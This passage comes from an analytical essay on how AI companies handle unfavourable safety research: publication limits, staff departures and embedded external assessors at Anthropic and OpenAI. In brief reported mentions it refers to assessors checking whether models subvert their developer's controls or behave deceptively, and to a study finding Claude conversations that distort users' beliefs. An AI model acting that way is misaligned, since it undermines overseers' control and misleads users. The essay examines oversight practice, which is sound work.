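It is less clear that any of this goes against Anthropic's interests. A company that says its product can replace an office worker is also telling investors how big the market is. That is why job loss scores a point for reputation in the framework.

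Two other Anthropic papers are better evidence, because their findings don't advertise the product. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and were not significantly faster. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in roughly one conversation in 1,300. Users tended to rate conversations with signs of distortion more highly, so fixing the problem might make customers less satisfied.

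A company that considered only product fit would have little reason to run either study and even less to publish it. The two studies show that Anthropic publishes some unfavourable findings, but nobody outside the company knows how many others it has withheld.

### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers needed approval from more people. Current and former staff said the company was reluctant to release results that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. They also said it had stopped a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publication might look like retaliation. Google DeepMind said its teams could still publish and contribute to research elsewhere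 under the new rules. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws.

A fixed publication delay applies to both good and bad results, so it looks more like a way to protect research from rivals than a way to avoid embarrassment. It can still make a safety finding less useful, because Google DeepMind releases models so often that customers might have moved on to a new one before a paper about its predecessor came out.

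A quality standard leaves more room for judgement. In 2020, Google managers asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. The paper covered problems including bias and energy use. Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said it ignored relevant research, such as work on making models more efficient. Gebru says Google fired her over the dispute, while Google said she had resigned. The paper was still published in 2021, and Google's objection drew far more attention to it.

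### What departing staff can establish

Some of OpenAI's safety staff also complained about constraints on publishing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for such systems, left that October partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision to work outside the industry.

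The departures of February 2026 provide less information about research. CNN (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, the former head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, had warned on leaving that "the world is in peril". Sharma was the first author of *Who's in Charge?*, which had appeared about two weeks earlier. He wrote that he had seen how hard it was for the company to let its values govern its actions, but he didn't accuse it of suppressing a study. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been in charge of all its safeguards.

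The OpenAI researcher in the same report, Zoë Hitzig, objected to advertising in ChatGPT. She thought people's private conversations could let advertisers manipulate them in ways that "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent". OpenAI said that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it keeps conversations private from advertisers. Hitzig's complaint is closer to a claim about an unstudied risk, because if she is right, the company began selling advertisements before anyone knew how to measure the danger.

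Leaks and resignations reveal conflict, so they are poor evidence about ordinary practice. Suppose a company finishes 200 studies on sensitive subjects and publishes 120 of them. It withholds 76 because they are inconclusive, badly designed or too useful to rivals, and 4 because they would embarrass the company. Those 4 cause arguments and are leaked. Every unpublished study that outsiders know about was then suppressed, although the company suppressed only one in twenty of the studies it didn't publish. Leaks and resignations also don't reveal the risks that nobody proposed studying, because there is no document to leak and no dispute to resign over.

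Other pressures keep conflicts hidden. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said he hadn't known about the clause on shares and was embarrassed by it, and the company released former staff from the agreements. California's SB 53 now protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it probably wouldn't protect an economist who disclosed an unpublished study of job losses.

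The tobacco and EPA files are better evidence because companies had to search for documents whether or not anyone had disputed them. AI developers have not had to do a search on that scale. The closest substitute is an outsider working inside the company.

### What embedded assessors may see

Companies used to invite outsiders mainly to test models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. After the attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies with access like an employee's.

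Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

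The first large report came three weeks later. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed staff about fifteen times and taken no payment. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster.

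Fear of competitors explains this better than embarrassment does, because Anthropic allowed the alarming conclusion to be published. Anthropic had also removed nothing from an earlier review on another subject, although the older terms allowed it to veto the whole review. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed the company's account of misaligned behaviour. However, it relied on a single internal report, so it may have contained fewer secrets.

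The arrangement has already revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public statement left out most of this doubt, though it wasn't false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but also judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

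Outsiders have to take METR's word for much of this. A committee of the British Parliament asked for the complete report, and on 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused. She accepted that the missing evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had raised the general problem in September. Scientists have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so an assessor can't simply certify that a company passed, and other researchers need the evidence to develop standards.

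OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | It can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or other evidence establishes it |
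| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then possibly the monitoring of models | It sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

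OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the removals affect its conclusions, and can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to list the access it asked for and didn't get. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's findings in full. These rights are valuable because they let readers see where evidence is missing. But Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

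### Whether an assessor would notice a missing study

Embedded assessors are fairly well placed to find withheld results on the subjects they came to study, and they can also find some gaps in testing. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, and Transluce could report that no test exists for a whole type of deception. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also lists finding blind spots as one purpose of such work.

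But the announced assignments are mostly about misaligned behaviour, dangerous abilities and safeguards, which developers already study heavily. None covers job loss, energy use or data labellers' pay. An assessor checking a training run for deception has no reason to find out whether anyone at OpenAI has ever studied if labelling violent material harms the people who do it. Outside scrutiny may therefore cover the same subjects the company already chose to research.

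Assessors also need to talk to employees to find gaps, because a study that nobody ran leaves few files. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "tell you what you’re missing". She complained that only two of the four organisations seemed free to speak to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. An employee whose proposal managers rejected might not want to ask them for approval to discuss it. OpenAI answered that assessors can request more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

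An assessor could learn more from an inventory that recorded, for each of a few dozen risks, whether the company had ever studied it, when, and with how many people, and whether managers had turned down a proposal to study it. The inventory would reveal little to competitors, since it needn't include results or methods. But it would show a plaintiff's lawyer which dangers the company had decided not to investigate, so developers would probably want legal protection before agreeing to one.
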